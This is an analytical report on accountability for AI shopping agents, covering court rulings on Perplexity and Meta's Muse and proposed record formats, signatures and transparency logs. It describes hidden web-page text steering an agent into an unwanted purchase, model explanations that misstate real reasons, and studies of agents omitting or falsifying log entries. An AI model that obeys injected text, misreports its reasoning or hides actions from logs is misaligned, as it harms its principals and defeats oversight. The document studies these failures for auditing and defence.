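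In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that customers' permission couldn't replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and held that the CFAA is about the people who do this, not the tools they use. So it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go directly through Facebook.

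The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. One of Amazon's concerns was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but that would presumably harm the customer more than Amazon.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and the union's Northern California affiliate had filed a joint brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The ruling fits well with the older legal view of software as a tool, but it is less favorable to customers than it first appears. If the customer is the one who enters Amazon's site, she is also the one who agreed to its terms, and she may be breaking them each time she sends an agent that Amazon has barred.

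The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it assessed only Amazon's likelihood of winning on the evidence so far. It left open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs. Cooley notes that the answer could change if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. A person could therefore give two assistants the same instruction to buy a kettle, without noticing any difference between them, and only the company whose assistant runs in a data centre might face a claim under the hacking statute.

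On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then challenged the factual basis of the decision. Its amended complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

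Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss Amazon's amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. The ruling allows Amazon to try to prove these claims, but neither company has won the case.

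Amazon used a technical block instead of a lawsuit to keep Meta's AI agent, Muse, out of its store. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon imposed the block after asking Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reported that customers who tried to shop through Muse saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to.

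Amazon argues that a company making purchases from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replies that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that, according to Meta, Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and a second agent approves whatever it sends online. Those safeguards help to show that the user wanted a purchase, but they don't address Amazon's complaint that nobody asked the shop for permission.

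Muse also runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If that machine is on Meta's servers and contacts shops directly, Meta would have a harder time than Perplexity did arguing that only the user had accessed Amazon. No court has yet considered the point.

Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each web request, and Amazon says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But any program can send that text, so an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. The piece recommends giving each agent a verifiable identity linked to the person it acts for, much like the delegation tokens South and colleagues propose.

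Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, relaying a report by Fortune, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion and describes fears that Muse could steer shoppers past the adverts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he doesn't rule out admitting outside agents if there is a fair exchange of value. Amazon and Meta are negotiating over access but have not reached an agreement. If they reach one, Muse will have Amazon's permission to enter the shop, but each user will still have to decide what it may buy there.

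### What a court or arbitrator would need to establish

Suppose the café owner refuses to pay for the £4,000 espresso machine and the wholesaler takes her to arbitration. The arbitrator would need to establish several specific facts, because knowing that the AI placed the order won't decide the case for either side.

1. **Whose system placed the order, and for whom.** An order from the café's account is good evidence that it was the café's act, but somebody may have stolen the login.
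2. **What the owner had authorised when the agent accepted.** Her instructions from January are little help if she changed the limit in March. If she had revoked the grant, the arbitrator would need the time at which the agent and the wholesaler each learned of it.
3. **What the wholesaler could see.** This includes any limit sent with the order, the café's earlier purchases, and anything the owner had told the wholesaler about her agent.
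4. **What both sides accepted.** They may have agreed to different versions of the terms, or the price may have been so strange that the wholesaler should have recognised a mistake.
5. **Why the agent ordered the machine.** If hidden text on the wholesaler's own page told it to, the wholesaler can hardly claim that it relied innocently on the order.
6. **What the owner did next.** If she learned of the order and used the machine for a month, she has probably ratified it.
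7. **Whether the website allowed agents.** A ban might give the wholesaler a separate claim or a right to cancel. It would be awkward for a wholesaler that had knowingly accepted the agent's orders all year to invoke the ban only now.

Even if the owner has to pay, she may have a claim against the company that supplied her agent. That claim would depend on the supplier's contract and on whether the agent broke an instruction or followed a vague one. The wholesaler is not involved in this second dispute, and evidence of what the owner told the agent matters much more than it did in the first.

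The owner may have trouble proving any of this. The wholesaler has the order and its web pages, the agent's supplier has the logs, and she may have only a chat history and a delivery note. If the wholesaler has since edited the page that contained the hidden text, it may be impossible to show why the agent bought the machine.

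## What should records of agreements, attestations and commitments contain?

Arbitration over the espresso machine would be easier for the café owner if she had a few short records made at the time. A grant would show what she had allowed her agent to buy, and an agreement would show the terms both sides accepted. An attestation would show that someone had checked the order against the grant, and a commitment would show what each side still owed.

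Grants, agreements, attestations and commitments are better kept as separate records than in one log, because they have different authors and lifetimes. The person delegating authority issues the grant and can end it on any day, while both sides sign the agreement. The software that checks an order signs an attestation, which may be valid for only five minutes. A commitment lasts until someone fulfils, cancels or breaks it.

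In the field lists below, "author's inference" marks a field that comes from the failures described in earlier sections, not from a published source.

### Grants

At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed how ready governments are to deal with people's AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish whom the agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Governments still have to build a way to confirm that a specific action is within an agent's authority.

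Eichholtzer said that every grant should record seven things, which are the first seven in this list.

| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose act will this be? | World Bank |
| Grantor | Who gave the permission? | World Bank |
| Actor | Which agent may use it? | World Bank |
| Permitted acts and limits | What may the agent do, and up to what amount? | World Bank |
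| Individual or joint exercise | Can the agent act alone, or must someone else agree? | World Bank |
| Validity and status | When does the grant run, and has anyone revoked it? | World Bank |
| Further delegation | May the agent pass any of this on? | World Bank |
| Source of the grantor's power | Why could the grantor give this permission? | Author's inference |
| Shared limits | Which other grants draw on the same budget? | Author's inference |

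The principal and the grantor are usually the same person in a café, but they differ in a company. When Jane, the finance director in ChainIT's example, lets an agent pay cloud vendors, her company, Acme, is the principal and Jane is the grantor. If Acme had never given Jane power over such payments, a record that named only Acme would not show that she lacked it. Eichholtzer calls the basis for acting for someone else "representation", and distinguishes it from a mandate and delegation.

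A record needs separate entries for a grant's validity period and its current status, because an end date written in January can't reflect a revocation in March. A service can check the grant in its own copy of the record or with an authoritative source, as Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service allows in real time. It can also accept a signed credential that the agent carries, which it can check offline. Eichholtzer compares this to a sealed letter of authority. Like an OAuth token, such a credential can remain usable after the authority behind it has ended, so expensive actions still need a live check.

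The World Bank's list is advice that no standard yet requires. The bank's partner, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), launched a focus group on identity for people and AI agents in July 2026 and scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris. The group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to the ITU's security standards group or to other bodies. It is still collecting one-page examples from governments. The World Bank recommends that governments start anyway by testing one transaction, from the grant of authority to its withdrawal.

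### Agreements

*Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement)* (Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2005) describes a format for agreements between computer systems. Each agreement has an optional name, a context and a set of terms. The context states who the parties are, which of them provides the service and when the agreement expires. Service terms describe what the provider will deliver, and guarantee terms describe the quality of that service.

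WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Language* lists four parts of each guarantee: the services it covers, the conditions under which it applies, the target, and any penalties or rewards. In one of the specification's examples, a bank's customer chooses an availability of 95, 98, 99 or 99.9 per cent, and the agreement defines availability as the probability of getting a reply within 15 seconds. The wholesaler's "delivery by Friday" would have benefited from a similar definition.

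WS-Agreement also requires anyone who modifies an agreement to replace its identifier, even if its name stays the same. The café and the wholesaler could call their deal "weekly beans" for years and still know which price was in force on a given day. The specification lets a party act through a proxy, but it has no dedicated field for the proxy's authority, and it leaves negotiation to other protocols.

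A working group including members from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Argonne National Laboratory wrote WS-Agreement. The Open Grid Forum published it as a Proposed Recommendation in May 2007 and later issued a corrected version, according to StandICT.eu's *Grid Resource Allocation Agreement Protocol Working Group (GRAAP)*. None of the newer designs below has comparable institutional support.

JACS, software that lets agents sign shared documents, mainly records who consented to what. Its *Multi-Agent Agreements* gives an example in which two parties agree that one may refund up to $25 on a particular order once the other approves. The document lists each party, its role, and whether it is an AI or a human. A signature policy sets the quorum (how many parties must sign) and, separately, how many witnesses and notaries must sign. In this example, both parties sign, and then a notary signs the final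 state.

The software then checks that each signature comes from a listed party in the right role. It also checks a hash of the terms, parties, policy and dates. Finally, it recalculates the agreement's status, because anyone could write "final" in the file.

The older format in JACS's *Creating and Using Agreements* attaches a question to a document, such as whether the agents agree to a contract. An agent can answer "agree", "disagree" or "reject", where "reject" means that it considers the question invalid or irrelevant. The quorum can be two out of three. That suits three café partners voting on a new oven, but it would be dangerous in a contract between the café and a wholesaler. If two of the three listed agents belonged to the café, the software could report the agreement as complete even though the wholesaler had never signed it.

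Neither JACS format has a dedicated field for the grant behind a signature. In the refund example, a reader can verify that both parties signed without learning whose money the refund would come from.

The "accord" in *Identity Accord Protocol* (Morrison, 2026) is closer to what a lawyer would expect. It is an agreement between two organisations, typically a mutual non-disclosure agreement. It contains the contract text and its hash, both companies' names and registry numbers, the purpose for which they may share information, the duration and the governing law. It can also contain topic tags that let software block forbidden disclosures. If the tags conflict with the written purpose, the written purpose prevails. Any record that mixes prose with machine-readable terms needs a rule for resolving such conflicts.

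Each side's entry also points to a delegation record, which states who may sign this accord, within what scope and for how long. The idea is good, but the current version undermines it by requiring the same person to grant and receive the delegation, so a company officer in effect certifies her own authority to sign. The companies also supply their own names and registry numbers, which anyone who needs assurance has to check elsewhere. AI agents may help prepare an accord, but they can't sign one.

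These designs offer little to someone who is affected by the result but never signed anything. Pinto (2026), in *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions*, gives the example of a platform that authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account. The authorisation and the receipt are both valid, but neither has to specify where Alice can complain or by when.

Pinto would attach a signed record to the authorisation. It would contain the forum that hears complaints, who may file one, how, by what deadline and under which procedure, and whether a complaint has any automatic effect, such as holding an action that hasn't happened yet. The authorisation would include a hash of this record, so the platform couldn't later substitute a forum more favourable to itself without detection.

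Several of Pinto's rules address ways such a right could be recorded but unusable in practice. The forum must also sign, to show that it has agreed to hear these complaints. Alice must be able to obtain the record without logging in to the account she has lost. The filing period, 30 days in Pinto's sample, runs from an event that someone can authenticate, such as delivery of the notice, because the platform could write any date on the notice itself. Software can report whether the platform chose the forum alone or with others, but it never reports that a forum is independent, which Pinto regards as a judgement about governance that signatures can't settle.

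| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who owes, and who is owed? | Andrieux and colleagues; Morrison |
| Agents | Which software acted for each party? | JACS |
| Terms | What will each side do? | Andrieux and colleagues |
| Exact version | Which text did both sides accept? | Andrieux and colleagues; JACS |
| Shared definitions | What do words such as "delivery" mean? | WSAG4J; Reid and colleagues |
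| Controlling text | Which wins if the prose and the data differ? | Morrison |
| Dates | When do the terms start and stop applying? | Morrison |
| Authority evidence for each side | Why could each agent accept these terms? | Morrison; Eberhardt and Habiba |
| Signatures and quorum | Who has signed, and who still must? | JACS |
| Dispute terms | Where, how and by when can someone complain? | Morrison; Pinto |
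| Commit point | Which step makes the terms binding? | Author's inference |

To show that an agent had authority to agree to a price, a record needs only a signed statement that the price is within the agent's authority, much like the price proofs in Roy and Singh's system. It shouldn't include a copy of the whole grant, which could reveal the agent's minimum price.

Morrison's and Pinto's proposals are Internet-Drafts, working papers that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lasts at most six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Both are individual proposals, and neither has been adopted. Morrison reports one implementation, still in development, with a single expected counterparty. JACS is available as software, but it follows its own project's format rather than an agreed standard.

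### Attestations, and whether an agent followed the terms

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) starts from a system that Kadaboina built for a consumer technology company. The system recorded exactly which version of the terms each human user had accepted and linked each acceptance to that user's previous one. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had agreed to the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them.

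Kadaboina calls this kind of record proof of acceptance. Proof of adherence would be a record for each action that cites the clause the agent considered and gives its decision and reasons. Suppose the café's agent accepts a wholesaler's terms in January, including a ban on reselling. The January record wouldn't show whether the agent considered the ban when it placed an unusually large order in March. An adherence record for the March order would at least contain a claim that it had.

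The proposal, whose title is Sanskrit for "consent", uses three types of record:

- A PolicyDocument contains a service's rules, broken into separate permissions, prohibitions and obligations. It has a version number and a hash. If a rule changes its meaning, it gets a new identifier.
- A ConsentRecord contains the visiting agent's answer to every rule, including whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. If the agent disputes one rule, the service blocks only the functions which that rule governs. The record also has a hash of the agent's model, tools and settings, because a replacement model may read the same rule differently.
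- An AdherenceEvent records one attempted action, the rule that applied, the decision (permit, deny or escalate) and the agent's reasoning in plain language.

Like Eberhardt and Habiba, Kadaboina checked every reachable state of a small model. Kadaboina's had three policy updates, two changes to the agent and four adherence events per consent. All nine properties held, including the rule that an agent can't use a service without consent. The accompanying code has 35 unit tests. On a laptop, the code took a median of 19 microseconds to hash a policy with ten rules and 265 microseconds to validate a trail of 1,000 events. Those times exclude network delays and the time to check signatures, which the code doesn't yet do.

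In a demonstration with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a marketing agent asked a data-analysis agent for help under a policy that banned profiling individual customers. The marketing agent's software blocked a request labelled "behavioural profiling" and allowed one labelled "statistical analysis". This shows that the records fit together, but the labels came from the marketing agent's side, so an agent that profiled customers under the label "statistical analysis" would have left records showing no violation. In the sample output, the consent record's signature field is empty.

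In comparing the two kinds of proof, Kadaboina goes too far by saying that adherence records prove compliance. A malicious agent could record that it understood a ban and then break it, as Kadaboina admits.

An agent with no bad intent can also give the wrong reasons. A language model generates its explanation as text, and that text may not match whatever led to the action. In experiments, researchers have put a hint in a question and found that models followed it without mentioning it in their explanations. The café's agent might write that it chose a wholesaler for its low price when the deciding factor was the wording of a web page.

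Kadaboina replies that these records should be compared with having no record at all, and that a party which acknowledged a ban and then broke it is easier to hold responsible than one which silently ignored the terms. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the records, and it suggests relying mainly on the rule, version, action and decision in an adherence event, which others can check, and treating the reasoning as a lead for investigators. Kadaboina's design also has a stricter mode, in which the service evaluates each event and the agent must wait for permission. The service then relies less on the agent's judgement, although it may still depend on what the agent says about its purpose.

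An adherence event is an attestation in which the issuer vouches for itself, so a record of any check should make that relationship visible.

| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who vouches for this? | Pinto |
| Issuer's relationship to the agent | Did the issuer check its own conduct? | Author's inference |
| Claim | What exactly does the issuer assert? | Author's inference |
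| Version checked | Which grant, terms or policy did the issuer examine? | Kadaboina |
| Method | Which rules did the checker apply? | Pinto |
| Expiry | When does the result stop counting? | Kadaboina |

A record can expire when an event occurs as well as on a set date. In Kadaboina's design, a consent can lapse when the service updates its policy, when the agent changes, or when either happens. A sanctions check on a supplier could expire after a day or as soon as the supplier changes owners.

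### Refusals and broken promises

NIST's tenets call for a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions. But a log of actions omits refused requests, such as an espresso machine purchase that a gateway blocked, and approved actions that were never carried out, such as a delivery that nobody made. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) therefore proposes signing a record of every authorisation decision, including refusals and approvals that lead to no action.

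The draft requires four disclosures, because a signed record can easily look stronger than it is.

1. **What the signature covers.** If the gateway signs at the moment of decision, the signature is evidence of what it decided. If it signs when someone retrieves the entry a month later, the signature is evidence only of what the ledger contains now.
2. **What establishes the order of decision and action.** The record must also state whether this mechanism is under the control of whoever produced the record.
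3. **Whether the producer also enforces the decision.** If an agent can pay only through the gateway, a refusal is good evidence that no payment followed. If the gateway merely gives advice, the agent may have paid anyway.
4. **How the parties arrived at any deadline.** A rule fixed beforehand, such as "three times the expected duration", lets others judge whether the deadline was sensible. B cites a measurement from an IETF mailing list in which a deadline was so short that it cut off about three quarters of long-running work. An auditor could have mistaken normal operation for a stream of violations.

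Unfulfilled commitments need an extra rule, because a promise that nobody keeps or cancels has no final event to log. Under B's draft, a system issues a record whenever it enters a state that others may need to know about. When the café pays, the wholesaler's system records that the wholesaler now owes the beans. If the system records nothing further, that claim still stands, and the café can hold the wholesaler to it. The record doesn't show whether the wholesaler is packing the order or has forgotten it.

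B also separates correspondence, where two records agree about what happened, from precedence, where the evidence establishes which event came first. Suppose the café's gateway has a record approving a £108 payment and the bank has a matching record of making it. The hashes would match even if the gateway had written its approval after the money left.

The gateway can establish the order by creating an unpredictable code when it approves the payment. The bank refuses to pay without the code and includes it in the receipt. The payment must then have come after the approval, even if either side's clock was wrong. The code must work only once, or a single approval could cover many payments. It must also expire, because it shows that the approval came first but not how long before the payment.

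Alternatively, both sides can have an outside service timestamp their records as events happen. If only the café does this, a reader must still trust the bank about the time of the payment. If neither method is available, the draft requires the record to state that it shows only correspondence.

Decision records can't cover systems that never request a decision, such as the agents in Salas's experiment that used direct credentials. The draft is an individual submission, intended as input for a proposed IETF working group. It draws on experience with a working authorisation system and on mailing-list discussions but reports no tests of its own.

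B's rules for deadlines and states fill two gaps in the four-part commitment that Munindar Singh's work inspired.

| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source agreement | Which version of which agreement created this? | Author's inference |
| Debtor | Who owes it? | Singh |
| Creditor | Who can demand it or waive it? | Singh |
| Condition | What has to happen first? | Singh |
| Result | What counts as doing it? | Singh |
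| Deadline and its rule | By when, and how did the parties set that time? | B |
| Backing | What has the debtor set aside? | Eberhardt and Habiba |
| Consequence of failure | What happens if the debtor doesn't perform? | WSAG4J |
| Current state | Is it owed, fulfilled, cancelled or broken, and since when? | B |

A record should give the state of each commitment separately, since an agreement can remain in force even when one side has broken part of it. WS-Agreement similarly tracks the state of the agreement, each service term and each guarantee separately, according to WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Overview*.

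### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, although the requirement does not apply yet. The logs are mainly for monitoring how the systems behave. According to the purposes reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, they must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

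Providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date as 27 July). The start dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* are now:

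- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

Kadaboina's paper presents August 2026 as a reason for urgency, so that part of its argument has lost force.

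An agent that buys coffee beans is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants probably will. Even for a high-risk agent, the three purposes concern risk and performance, so a company could probably log enough to satisfy them without recording who granted the agent its authority. Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. In England a party generally has six years to sue on an ordinary contract, so a business that deletes its records after six months may be sued when it no longer has the evidence.

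### A record set for one order of beans

The records below are the author's illustration and follow no official template. All names, numbers and times are fictional. An asterisk marks a field the author inferred, and the other fields come from the sources given above. On Friday 8 January 2027, a café's agent orders six kilograms of beans at £18 a kilogram.

The owner signed grant G17 on 4 January.

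| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | Corner Café Ltd |
| Grantor | Sara Ali |
| Source of the grantor's power* | Sole director of the company |
| Actor | Purchasing agent P1, which has its own key |
| Permitted acts and limits | Order and pay for coffee beans from Northside Beans, up to £300 a calendar month |
| Individual or joint exercise | P1 may act alone |
| Validity and status | 4 January to 31 March 2027; active at 10:05 on 8 January |
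| Further delegation | None |
| Shared limits* | No other grant uses this budget; £108 already spent in January |

The two agents settled on version 2 of agreement A42 after P1 rejected a price of £19.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Corner Café Ltd, buyer; Northside Beans Ltd, seller |
| Agents | P1 for the café; S4 for Northside |
| Terms | Six kilograms of House Blend for £108 |
| Exact version | Version 2, hash beginning 7c1e |
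| Shared definitions | "Delivery" means arrival at the café; the price includes tax and carriage |
| Controlling text | The written terms prevail over the data fields |
| Dates | From confirmation until both sides have performed |
| Authority evidence | Café: attestation T9. Northside: signed statement that S4 may sell at this price |
| Signatures and quorum | Both companies' gateways have signed; the terms require both |
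| Dispute terms | English law; complaints to the marketplace's arbitrator within 30 days of delivery |
| Commit point* | Northside's signed confirmation, at 10:04 |

Before P1 could accept, the café's policy gateway issued attestation T9.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The café's policy gateway |
| Issuer's relationship to the agent* | Same company, but separate software that P1 can't change |
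| Claim* | Version 2 of A42 is within G17 |
| Version checked | G17 as it stood at 10:02; A42 version 2 |
| Method | Fixed rules for product, seller and monthly total (£108 + £108 = £216, below £300) |
| Expiry | 10:12, or sooner if G17 or A42 changes |

The gateway signed two decisions that morning. It made the first after P1 read a web page with hidden instructions.

| Field | Decision D30 | Decision D31 |
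|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse to buy a £4,000 espresso machine, which is outside G17 | Allow one payment of £108 under A42 version 2 |
| What the signature covers | The decision, signed as the gateway made it at 09:58 | The decision, signed as the gateway made it at 10:05 |
| Evidence of order | No purchase followed | A single-use code, which the bank requires and prints on its receipt; the bank is outside the café's control |
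| Does the producer enforce? | Yes, P1 has no other way to buy | Yes, P1 has no other way to pay |
| Deadline and its rule | None | The code expires at 10:15, after twice the bank's stated maximum of five minutes |

Northside's confirmation created two commitments.

| Field | Commitment C1 | Commitment C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source agreement* | A42 version 2 | A42 version 2 |
| Debtor | Corner Café Ltd | Northside Beans Ltd |
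| Creditor | Northside Beans Ltd | Corner Café Ltd |
| Condition | Northside confirms the order (met at 10:04) | The café pays £108 (met at 10:06) |
| Result | Payment of £108 | Delivery of six kilograms of House Blend |
| Deadline and its rule | 17:00 on 8 January, the close of business on the day of confirmation | Noon on 12 January, the end of the next Tuesday delivery round |
| Backing | £108 reserved in the café's account | Six kilograms set aside in Northside's stock |
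| Consequence of failure | Northside may sell the beans to someone else | Full refund |
| Current state | Fulfilled at 10:06 | Owed since 10:06 |

If the beans haven't arrived by noon on Tuesday, the café's software should add an entry recording that C2 is overdue and leave the earlier entry unchanged. The owner could then send A42, C2 and the bank's receipt to the arbitrator without handing over her agent's entire chat history.

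Filling in all these fields by hand would be too much work for a £108 coffee order, but software can generate nearly all of them from the order, and the marketplace can supply the definitions and dispute terms once for all its members. The owner only has to decide what goes into G17.

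## What can these records prove, and to whom?

Suppose the beans never arrive, and the café owner sends the arbitrator her agreement with Northside, the unfulfilled commitment and the bank's receipt. Her best document is Northside's signed confirmation. The arbitrator might draw six conclusions from it, but the signature alone supports only the first, and even that one needs some further evidence.

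| Conclusion | Does it follow from the signature? | What else the arbitrator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Northside signed this exact text | Nearly | Evidence that the key was Northside's on 8 January and that nobody had stolen it |
| The signer could bind Northside | No | A grant, in force at the time, from someone with the power to give it |
| The statement is true | No | Evidence of the same fact from another source |
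| Northside signed before the café paid | No | An outside timestamp, or a single-use code that links the two events |
| Northside had the beans | No | Its stock ledger, or confirmation from whoever stores the beans |
| Nobody left anything out | No | A complete record that Northside doesn't write |

Businesses replace their keys, so the key that Northside uses today may not be the one it used in January. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that checking an old signature requires trusted evidence of which key was valid at the time. They add that a valid key links a record to an account but doesn't prove that the account's holder has authority to bind an organisation. The company e-mail address in the Recovery Express case had the same weakness.

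Kainan and Hershman (2026) describe a similar limit in *Agentic process evidence*. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a text and that nobody has changed it since, but the text may still be false or leave out important facts.

A time written inside a record is the signer's own claim. An outside timestamping service can sign the record's hash together with the current time, and *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that adds such a timestamp to the sealed record of an agent's session. A timestamp of 10:04 shows that the record existed by then, but the record could be much older.

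The value of a signed statement also depends on who is relying on it. Northside signed a statement that it had set aside six kilograms of beans. That is strong evidence against Northside, which can't easily disown it. A bank considering a loan to Northside against its stock would still want someone to check that the beans were there.

### Why an agent's own log can't show that it is complete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao turns this into a narrower claim that an auditor can check. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must fall within a grant that a person approved beforehand, and the grant must specify the recipient and the file's hash. Three separate systems hold the evidence: the agent's log, the authorisation server's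 list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

- **First email:** All three records match, so the email met the policy.
- **Second email:** The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant. This one email disproves the firm's claim about March.
- **Third email:** The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls the result undecidable, because a missing record doesn't prove a missing approval.
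- **Fourth email:** The agent's signed log lists three emails, and its signatures verify. The gateway delivered four. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can yet tell who sent the extra one.

Zhao also proves that the agent's log could never have confirmed the claim. Suppose that in one version of March the agent sends two approved emails, and in another it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including the signatures, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both cases. A verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the second. The proof assumes that the agent and its team may omit actions from the log but never invent them. If they can also invent them, the log is even weaker evidence.

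The café has the same difficulty showing that no purchase followed decision D30, in which its gateway refused to buy the espresso machine. An arbitrator who doubts the café's claim should compare its records with Northside's orders and the bank's statement.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks that run AI agents and write their logs. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. The researchers then made one program, aider, falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, verified all 28 false logs because it detects only changes made after the program writes an entry. Even without interference, the logs of another program, SWE-agent, were missing some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

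Dai and colleagues detected altered logs more reliably by comparing them with a separate record than by having people or a model read them. They altered one item in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals, while human readers flagged 37 and 10 per cent. The researchers then compared logs with a ledger that their test environment kept outside the agent software. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The researchers controlled the ledger, so the result doesn't carry over to a company that runs both the agent and the record it presents as independent.

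Numbering the entries can also reveal an omission. *HANSARD* (2026) describes monitors that number everything passing through a channel, so if someone removes entry 57, the jump from 56 to 58 shows that an entry is missing. But this works only on channels that have a monitor, and someone must also decide which events need an entry. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that an existing standard for numbered log messages can help detect lost messages but doesn't specify which steps must produce a message.

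### Append-only logs and inclusion proofs

The café and Northside could instead send their signed records to an outside log that nobody can alter undetected. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard design for such logs, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), from its work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Under this design, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt. The standard concentrates on software supply chains, so a log of agents' purchases would be a new use for it.

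The receipt contains an inclusion proof, which lets a reader confirm that a record is in the log without downloading the log. In the usual design, the service hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single "root" hash remains. It then signs the root and the number of records, which together form a checkpoint. To prove that Northside's confirmation is one of eight records, the service supplies three other hashes. The reader combines them in order with the confirmation's own hash and should arrive at the signed root. As *PCM* (2026) explains, a log of $n$ records needs a proof of only

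$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

hashes, so even a log of a million records needs just 20.

If the service later edits or deletes an old record, the root changes and no longer matches earlier checkpoints. A dishonest service could still show the café one history and Northside another. Outside witnesses make this detectable by signing only checkpoints that are consistent with every earlier one they have seen.

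The web already uses logs of this kind for the certificates that let a browser verify a site's identity. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that the logs let a site's real owner discover when a company has issued a certificate to the wrong person, though they don't prevent the company from issuing it. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires log entries for certificates issued after 30 April 2018 and stops users from visiting sites whose certificates don't comply.

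A bank could adopt a similar rule and refuse any payment approval that lacks a receipt from a log it trusts. The café's gateway would then have to log every approval meant for the bank. But the rule affects only records that someone later has to present. If the agent buys an espresso machine through another account with another bank, nobody asks for a receipt and the log won't show the purchase.

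Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them. Some logs can also prove that a particular record is absent, but even if a log has no record of the espresso machine, the machine might still be in the café's kitchen. Entries may also not follow the order in which statements were signed, because a company may sign one statement on Monday and another on Tuesday but register the second one first.

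### Three hotels, each with one deal

An outside log can include only what the parties will disclose, and competitors disclose very little. Eberhardt and Habiba initially hypothesised that a shared record of a negotiation would help organisations reconstruct decisions better than separate signed logs would, but their example of an airline booking three hotels from one budget weakened that hypothesis.

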